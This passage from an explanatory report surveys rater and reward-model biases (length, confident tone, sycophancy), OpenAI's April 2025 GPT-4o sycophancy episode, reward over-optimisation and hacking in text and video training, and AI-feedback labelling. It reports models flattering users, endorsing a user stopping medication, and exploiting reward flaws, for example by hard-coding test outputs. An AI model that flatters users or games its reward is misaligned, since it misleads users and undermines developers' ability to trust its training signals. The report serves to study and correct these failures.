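| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins over the starting model, normal PPO | Wins when the reward was length alone |
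|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The WebGPT figure is probably a little extreme, because few length bands contained responses from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share not due to length was 15%.

For the last column, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policies did about as well as normally trained ones. The judges were language models rather than humans, and they may favour length too. But the longest of eight responses from the untrained model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those responses were longer than the length-trained ones. Training for length therefore changed more than the word count. The team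 guesses that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to get longer.

The raters' labels favoured longer answers much less strongly than the reward model did. Always picking the longer WebGPT answer would match the raters' choice only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned almost nothing from most pairs. The few pairs they predicted confidently were mostly ones where length favoured one answer, including some where the raters had chosen the other.

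Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that quality ratings rose with response length only until the responses became repetitive.

Formatting probably works similarly, since headings and bullet points make an answer look organised before anyone has read it. Lambert groups formatting habits with verbosity and considers both easier to detect and reduce in training than sycophancy. A program can count words and bullet points more easily than it can tell deserved praise from flattery.

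### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to write authoritatively in some cases and cautiously in others. Crowdworkers then marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

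| Tone | Responses with a factual error, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The confident responses contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but raters reported errors in the confident ones less than a third as often. The researchers checked 300 responses, about 60 in each of five styles, so their percentages are rough. They also knew what they were testing for, but the gap for confident text is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain. Complicated language had no comparable effect on how many errors raters reported.

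Raters also give little weight to factual errors, even when they notice them. In the same project, one group of raters gave overall ratings and another marked errors. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Confident responses also got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality, though good answers may sound more assured.

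Preference training could make this worse by teaching models to sound confident. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality rating. The models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### First impressions

Lambert describes prefix bias as the tendency for the beginning of a response to disproportionately affect which response raters prefer. This may happen because raters decide before they finish reading, as participants often did in a reading study by de Langis and colleagues. Raters can therefore prefer a response for its strong opening and may miss a mistake in its last paragraph.

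Lambert does not estimate the size of this effect. A developer could measure it by swapping the opening sentences of two responses and checking how often raters' choices follow the opening.

There is better evidence that an early impression affects later judgements. Hosking and colleagues mixed in responses that models had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters quickly decided a response was bad and then found faults that fit that judgement.

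### Agreement with the user

Agreement is harder to study than length because it is often correct. A model should agree with a user who is right.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias towards sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a model that predicted raters' choices from these features. The model was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. No single feature changed the probability that raters would choose a response by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful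 responses.

The team then built a harder test from 266 common misconceptions. In each case, a user states the misconception, and one response agrees convincingly while the other corrects it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable response above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeable response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable response still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had selected each agreeable response from 4,096 attempts using another reward model, so these figures apply to very persuasive flattery rather than typical answers.

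Human raters also preferred the corrections with explanations overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters weren't the people who held the mistaken beliefs, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement. More likely, they couldn't tell which response was true, since they weren't able to look anything up. This is a different problem from users rewarding flattery and needs a different remedy.

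*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement across ordinary preference data, which neither 2023 experiment had done. It covered three datasets, including one from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. A language model graded how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim was valid. On two sets of test examples, it matched human judgements of inappropriate agreement about 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the other, minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

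| Dataset | All comparisons | User makes a valid factual claim | User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. HH-RLHF's raters preferred agreement more strongly where it was deserved. Worryingly, visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured validation most when someone was wrong about a moral or personal question. Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly the other way. The datasets differ in their prompts, raters and instructions, so this comparison can't show which difference matters.

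Rewarding agreement can cause problems even when the agreement is deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general, but they didn't train models on such datasets to test this.

### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three families of open models whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. They measured sycophancy by testing whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

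Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training. On the advice test, the three models scored 41%, 53% and 48% after pretraining. Training on demonstrations raised those scores to 77%, 84% and 75%, and preference training then changed them by no more than four points. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. It made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer.

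This is good evidence that raters aren't to blame for everything, but they may still be to blame for some of it. The three model families were trained on fixed preference pairs with DPO or a similar method, rather than with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Public preference datasets also often contain labels made by AI. The demonstrations could carry raters' biases too, if they came from models that had already been through preference training. The advice test counts emotional validation as sycophantic, although a grieving user may well deserve it.

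Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed results with Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic at the start. They argued that training with a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but the sycophancy remained.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. In one widely shared conversation, it congratulated someone who had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication.

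OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The second and fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users.

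During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several weighted rewards. The company believes that the changes together reduced the influence of its primary signal, which had kept the model from becoming too sycophantic. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up more than 40% of the weight, the flattering answer gets the higher total, and training favours it even though the primary signal still ranks the two correctly. OpenAI's post doesn't give the real weights, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. It is therefore unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs data.

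OpenAI's checks before release failed in different ways:

- **Automated tests** generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage it.
- **Expert testers** didn't name sycophancy as a problem. Some said that the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new version.

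OpenAI chose the positive numbers over the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a poor check on this change because such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also used to train the model. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that learns to flatter from their clicks will also do well in the trial.

A later Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, supports the idea that people reward flattery. Lee (2026) describes it in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on AI flattery. Eleven AI models endorsed advice seekers' actions 49 percentage points more often than human respondents did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, people who talked to a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that model more and were keener to use it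 again.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process and let some users try updates early. Most importantly, it committed to letting testers' judgement block a release over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

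### How sycophantic are recent models?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, about 3,300 messages designed to draw out undeserved agreement. The models gave in at rates ranging from 0.18% to 47.88%, which shows that developers can make a model that rarely does so. The figures don't measure how often users meet the problem, because the messages were deliberately difficult and newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

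On average, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the average rate of wrong agreement by about seven percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to information about the user rather than to the extra text.

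### How well do the corrections work?

Length is the easiest bias to correct because developers can measure it exactly. One approach is to add it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) + γ × (length of A − length of B) )

Training estimates γ, the effect of each extra word, along with the scores. Suppose raters prefer an answer that is 100 words longer 62% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.5. If γ is 0.005, length accounts for the whole gap and the two answers get equal scores. The developer leaves out the length term when scoring new responses. Some long answers win because they contain more useful information, and this method may remove credit for that too.

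Length is also one of the four measurements that Oprea and Bâra give their reward models. They call the method bias-aware, but the improvement they report is in predicting raters' labels, which a model can do better by learning the raters' biases. Their model also lets length interact with the text's content, so a developer can't remove the bias just by deleting one term.

Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from the preference data until the longer response won no more often than the shorter one, with uneven results. On Stack, this eliminated the reward model's correlation with length, and the resulting policy wrote shorter responses that beat normal PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Subtracting a length penalty from the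 reward made training fail on two of the three datasets.

Counter-examples worked better. The team added pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question was labelled better than a preferred answer to a different question. A reward model can't rank these pairs correctly by length alone. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy. The policy's responses shrank from 230 tokens to 139, though they were still longer than before PPO, and judges preferred them almost as often as before.

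The effect of confidence is harder to correct. The raters who missed so many errors in confident text were already scoring factual accuracy separately, which should help in principle, and their instructions told them to look facts up. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair, too little time to verify every claim in two product descriptions. NVIDIA's guidelines also require fact-checking, but such rules will probably work only if the developer pays for the time and checks that raters follow them. Longer checking might also weaken the effect of first impressions, but there is little direct evidence on that.

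To reduce sycophancy, a developer can add pairs in which a polite correction is preferred to an agreeable falsehood. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking whether the labels favour agreement when users are wrong, and rebalancing the data if they do, but they haven't tested this in training. The wording of guidelines also affects sycophancy. When they asked a model to write grading criteria for "supportiveness", it produced criteria that rewarded validating the user's views. They used an LLM judge to train a small Llama model on 20 sets of criteria like this and on 20 that favoured the opposite qualities. The rate of undeserved agreement was 39.9% with the first group and 36.9% with the second. The researchers had picked qualities likely to cause trouble, so careless wording would usually do less harm.

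Sharma and colleagues tried the simpler correction of putting a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation before the reward model scored it. This reduced sycophancy but left much of it in place. They also suggest pooling more raters' choices, which can help with misconceptions that most raters recognise. For the hardest misconceptions, the response that the Claude 2 reward model picked from 4,096 was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have cut this only to about 25%, because the policy had been instructed to be sycophantic and, for some misconceptions, never wrote a truthful response.

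## What happens when a model is trained hard against a reward model?

Training favours the responses that score highest, whether or not the scores are right. It can therefore turn a small bias in raters' choices into a large change in the model's behaviour, as happened with length in the WebGPT data. Responses usually improve at first, but they can get worse if training continues, which is called over-optimisation. Many researchers call exploiting a reward model's errors "reward hacking".

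### Why training finds the errors

Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus a random error, and the errors vary as much as the quality does. If both follow bell curves, responses that score 2 points above average are on average only 1 point better, and the other point is error. Selecting for higher scores still raises quality, but only half as fast as it raises the scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that this kind of random error can't explain why quality eventually falls.

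The fall probably happens because the policy moves away from the responses that raters compared. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Beyond some point extra words stop helping, but the data contains no answers that long, so no label corrects the error.

Testing a reward model on more comparisons of the usual kind won't reveal such errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, differing only in their random seeds. On summaries, the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter models clustered tightly around 71%. But when two of these models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Each reward model also gave its own choice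 a much higher score than the others did.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a simulated rater

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always preferring the response it scored higher. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and optimised a policy against each proxy. They treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

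The team measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL distance from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: true reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b log d)

Here a sets the early rate of improvement and b sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

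For best-of-n, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows an illustrative case with a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Responses to choose from (n) | KL distance | d | True reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/2b, which is 2 here. Most of the gain comes from the first ten responses, and choosing from 60,000 gives a lower true reward than choosing from ten. With the same values of a and b, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at a d of about 20, or a KL distance of about 400. The real coefficients differ between the two methods, but reinforcement learning did need far more KL both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. A KL distance that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

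One of the team's prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The response with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" when there were ten to choose from, and a sentence about a tornado full of debris when there were 100. From the first to the second, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit, because b fell smoothly as they grew. In the illustrative case, halving b doubles the best achievable reward. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times made almost no difference, whereas using 8,000 different ones clearly helped. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better. Its true reward still peaked at almost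 the same KL distance.

### What the simulation leaves out

The gold model, which takes the place of a human rater, can also give wrong scores. In the riddle example, the highest-scoring of 30,000 responses was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, above "A sponge". The experiment counts such mistakes as true quality, so it measures how far a proxy departs from its labels and leaves out any gap between those labels and what people want. Biases that raters share, such as missing errors in confident text, would be a further source of error.

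The simulated labels also contained no random noise. The proxies had the same architecture as the gold model, so they may have shared errors with it that people wouldn't make. The policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for more capable systems.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so the labels can't be used to identify a response better than the best of those, and the best of a random sample improves very slowly as the sample grows. In the simplest version of the theory, going from a thousand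 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only 41%.

The theory also implies that a developer should let the KL distance grow with log M, because moving the policy further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. With the smallest proxy, a formula based on log M itself fitted about as well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact curve. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and they still used simulated labels.

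### Exploited rewards in video generation

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, studied models that edit video clips on request, for example by changing a walker's coat. They repeated frames to make three worse copies of each edit, ranging from a slight stutter to a frozen picture. A combined reward for appearance and consistency between frames scored one of the copies highest in 97% of cases, but human raters preferred the original edit to the stuttering copies in 96% to 98% of votes.

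A frozen clip gets a perfect consistency score because its frames are identical. Without the consistency term, a copy still came first in 62% of cases. The learned reward models VideoScore and VideoReward put a copy first in 80% and 76% of cases. Choosing at random among the four clips would do so 75% of the time, so the models' overall scores barely reflected lost motion. VideoReward's separate score for motion quality did much worse, putting a copy first in 98% of cases.

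When the team trained a video editor against the combined reward, motion fell by 61%, while an automatic measure of how well the clip matched the text improved. Training a second video model against the same reward increased its motion by 19%, but training it against VideoScore cut motion by 42%. It is therefore hard to predict from a reward model's flaws alone which ones a particular policy will exploit.

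Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, found a similar loss of motion in text-to-video generation. Over 1,000 training steps against a fixed reward model, the average score rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a standard measure of motion fell from 68 to 28. The reward model scored generated videos above real ones from the start, and the gap had doubled by the end. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) describes another common failure, in which scores stop distinguishing better videos from worse ones as training goes on.

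### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

The KL penalty is the usual first defence, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it only had the same effect as stopping training early. At any KL distance, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a similar simulation in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. A KL penalty of 0.2 prevented over-optimisation but noticeably reduced final quality, because a strong penalty prevents some real improvements as well as false ones.

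A weak penalty leaves the policy very sensitive to errors in the reward model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that an error in a response's score multiplies its relative probability under the best policy by e^(error/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the reward model overrates one by half a point. With β = 0.5, the policy becomes 2.7 times too likely to write the overrated response relative to the other. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 22,000.

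Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. Aouad and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which DPO and similar methods produced the same rise and fall in quality. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. Suppose four reward models give a response 1 point each and a fifth mistakenly gives it 6. The average is 2, but the developer can instead use the lowest score, which is still 1. The developer can also subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. The variance here is 4, so a penalty of half the variance reduces the final score to 0.

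Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models. When they used either the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, they saw no over-optimisation in best-of-n, even with 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. A plain average still allowed over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, ensembles also needed a KL penalty, but 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model required.

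Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and got less encouraging results. Summaries chosen by an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, against 85% for those chosen by a single reward model. They measured these win rates with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so the figures may be too high. Ensembles whose members shared one pretraining run won 87% of the time, because the members made more similar mistakes. However, pretraining each member separately is expensive.

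Even the separately pretrained ensembles had serious failures. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were in list format. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of the model's responses were. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. All the reward models gave high scores to these features, so their agreement didn't show that the scores were right.

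Monteiro Paes and colleagues' theory explains this. As an ensemble grows, errors that differ between members cancel out, and the result approaches that of training on the members' average score. If every member overrates lists, so does the average, and adding more members of the same kind doesn't help.

### Flatter scores and larger reward models

Reward shaping changes the scores before the policy trains on them. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing a response's raw score with its Bradley-Terry probability of beating a reference response. A response 3 points ahead of the reference gets a reward of 0.953, and one 6 points ahead gets 0.998, so the policy gains little from pushing the score higher still. However, shaping doesn't change the order of the scores, so if the reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one, the bad answer still gets the higher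 reward.

Lian and colleagues instead flattened the scores while training the reward model. They added pairs of acceptable videos labelled as ties, which made the reward model less likely to give a few of them very high scores. Its accuracy hardly changed (78.3% against 77.6%), but the motion-quality score of a video generator trained against it rose from 0.17 to 0.33, and the generator's human-fidelity score rose from 0.87 to 0.90. The motion result is weak evidence because it comes from VideoReward's motion score, which Li and colleagues later found is nearly always higher for clips with less motion.

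Larger reward models help in simulations, and Coste and colleagues found further gains from ensembles at each size they tested. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models still disagreed with one another as size increased, at least up to 3 billion parameters. Lian and colleagues saw clear gains from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and smaller ones from 8 billion to 14 billion.

Li and colleagues had more success by giving their reward model information it lacked, the differences between successive frames. They also trained it to prefer original edits to copies with less motion and to copies with random motion. It then ranked the original first in every case on the main test, and training a model against it left motion almost unchanged. A developer has to know about the flaw before making this kind of fix.

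### Fresh labels between rounds

New labels on the latest policy's responses correct the reward model errors that the policy is now exploiting. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total movement d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b d log k to the true reward. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 4, four rounds would raise it from 2.6 to 4.0. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which the team didn't test.

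*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds, again with a simulated rater. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original policy each time was the most reliable approach, though it limited how much the policy could build on earlier rounds. Anthropic's roughly weekly updates in 2022 offer limited evidence that repeated rounds also help with human raters.

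In video generation, quality can collapse within a few hundred training steps, too fast for people to label new examples. Su and colleagues therefore retrain the reward model automatically, updating it about ten times for each generator update. The reward model learns to score good real videos above both poor real videos and the generator's latest output. After 600 steps, the measure of motion had risen from 68 to 87 and the average of six quality measures from 81.4 to 84.1, but image quality had fallen from 67.9 to 64.4.

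Retraining on new output wasn't enough by itself. In a version that didn't also keep the generator close to good real videos, motion fell to 17 by step 450. The method also assumes that a good real video is always better than a generated one, an assumption that will become less reliable as generators improve.

### Do verifiable rewards avoid the problem?

A verifiable reward avoids the errors of a learned reward model, since a wrong answer to an equation fails the check however persuasive it sounds. But a policy can still exploit whatever the check leaves out. For example, a program might pass its tests by hard-coding the expected outputs without solving the general problem.

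The video experiments show how easily this can happen with automatic measures. Li and colleagues tested two measures of consistency between frames, neither trained on human preferences, and both always ranked a copy with less motion first. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a policy to write summaries that stayed faithful to the source. The reward was learned, but its target was narrow and factual. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, because leaving out details reduces the chance of an error.

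Verifiable rewards therefore avoid the problem only when the check covers everything that matters, as it nearly does for a mathematical answer. In other cases, the problem moves from the reward model to the design of the check. That is often an improvement, because a developer can read a set of tests and add a missing one once someone notices the gap.

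## How well can models replace human raters?

Developers can't automatically check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, and people can't label responses as fast as a policy produces them, so developers increasingly have language models make the comparisons instead. Labels from this AI feedback have the same form as human raters' labels and work with the same training methods, so whether they can replace human labels depends on whether they are as good.

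### How a model judges a pair

The simplest method is to prompt an existing model. The developer puts the user's message, the two responses and some instructions in one prompt that asks which response is better. The LLM judge can write out its verdict, or the developer can read off the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as the next token. For the egg question, these might be 0.60 and 0.20, with the rest on other tokens. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.75 and 0.25.

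The developer then swaps the two responses and asks the model again, because the order can affect the answer. If the model gives the correct response a 75% probability when it appears first and 55% when it appears second, the average is 65%. Unlike a rater's all-or-nothing choice, this label includes a degree of confidence. A reward model trained on it would be trained towards a score gap of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, between the two responses.

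LLM judges became popular after a 2023 paper by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions, and people and GPT-4 compared the answers. The researchers counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%.

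The six chatbots differed widely in quality, which made many of the comparisons easy. GPT-4 agreed with people close to 100% of the time when one chatbot was far better than the other, but about 70% of the time when the two were evenly matched. The evenly matched pairs are more like the ones a developer needs to label late in training.

When people saw GPT-4's reasoning on a comparison where they had disagreed with it, they called its judgement reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their own choice 34% of the time. They may have noticed something they had missed, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded them.

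### Written principles in place of raters

Anthropic took a different approach to AI feedback in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The "constitution" was a list of short written principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response. It replaced human labels on harmlessness in two stages:

1. **Revision.** A model already trained to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. The researchers had it criticise its own answer in light of a principle picked at random, and then rewrite the answer. They trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers.
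2. **Comparison.** The revised model wrote two responses to each prompt. A judge model received one of 16 principles, again at random, and chose the response that fitted it better. These choices trained a reward model, which then trained the policy.

Constitutional AI replaced the human raters who judged harm but kept those who judged helpfulness. Its second stage used about 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. The model it started from had also learned from human preferences.

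Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained entirely on human labels, and about as helpful. The resulting models were also less evasive, and tended to explain their objection to a request rather than just decline it. With too much training, though, the model added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. A written principle doesn't prevent over-optimisation, because the policy still trains against a reward model that can be wrong.

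The researchers also had the judge reason in writing before it chose. This improved its choices but pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, even when it was unclear which response was better. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% made training more stable.

The main practical advantage of a model judge is speed. A developer who changes the rule on medical questions can rerun the judge on the whole dataset, whereas human raters would need new instructions, retraining and weeks of work. The principles the judge follows are also short enough for outsiders to read and criticise, although it is harder to inspect how the judge applies them to a particular case.

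### Do AI labels train an equally good model?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a reward model on an AI judge's labels, then trains a policy on the reward model's scores. The best-known direct comparison with human labels is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023). It used PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, as the judge, and human evaluators assessed the finished policies.

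| Task and measure | Imitation only | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins over the imitation model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins over the imitation model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

Evaluators who directly compared a policy trained on human labels with one trained on model labels were almost evenly split, on both summaries and helpful dialogue. The largest version of PaLM 2 matched human labels on summaries 78% of the time, about as often as people match each other on the same kind of data. The smallest version matched them 63% of the time. When researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, the smallest version chose the same position, first or second, in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest.

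The researchers repeated the summary experiment with a judge the same size as the policy, to test whether RLAIF works only because the policy picks up the skills of a larger judge. The trained policy still beat the imitation model 68% of the time. When they dropped the reward model and had the judge score each response during training, the win rate rose to 74%, perhaps because a reward model trained on old responses goes out of date as the policy changes.

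The team put the cost of an AI label at about 6 cents. Each comparison of summaries needed about 830 tokens of input and 61 of output, and the judge saw every pair in both orders. At GPT-4's prices in 2023, that gives

2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) = $0.057

The estimate for human labels used Google Cloud's rate of 11 cents per 50 words. A post and two summaries averaged 304 words, so each human label cost $0.67, nearly twelve times as much as a model's label. That covers one quick reading of a short text. A pair of long technical answers costs far more to label well, and NVIDIA pays three to five raters for each pair. Model prices per token have fallen a great deal since 2023, but newer model judges also use many more tokens.

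### Reward models that reason before scoring

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, describes one with 27 billion parameters. The model writes principles suited to the prompt, criticises each response against them, and then scores each from 1 to 10. For the egg question, it might put accuracy about food safety first, point out that four weeks is the figure for raw eggs, and give scores of 8 and 3.

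The team trained the model by reinforcement learning on existing preference data. The reward was +1 if the model gave its highest score to the response labelled best, and −1 otherwise. The model learned to write its own principles and criticisms, but the preference labels still determined which ones counted as good.

Because the model writes a different assessment each time, a developer can run it repeatedly and add up the scores. Its average on four benchmarks rose from 69.9 with one run to 71.0 with 32, and to 72.8 when a second, smaller model filtered out the weaker assessments. This is a modest gain for 32 times the computing. At the 2023 prices above, 32 runs on a pair of summaries would cost 91 cents, more than the human label.

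Reasoning helps most when a wrong response can sound right. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) consists of pairs of answers to difficult questions, with one objectively correct answer in each pair. GPT-4o did little better than guessing, while o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, chose correctly about 75% of the time. Working through the problem lets a judge detect errors that a quick reading would miss. On RewardBench 2, however, the small single-score model from Skywork beat the prompted general-purpose models of 2025.

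### Position, length and self-preference

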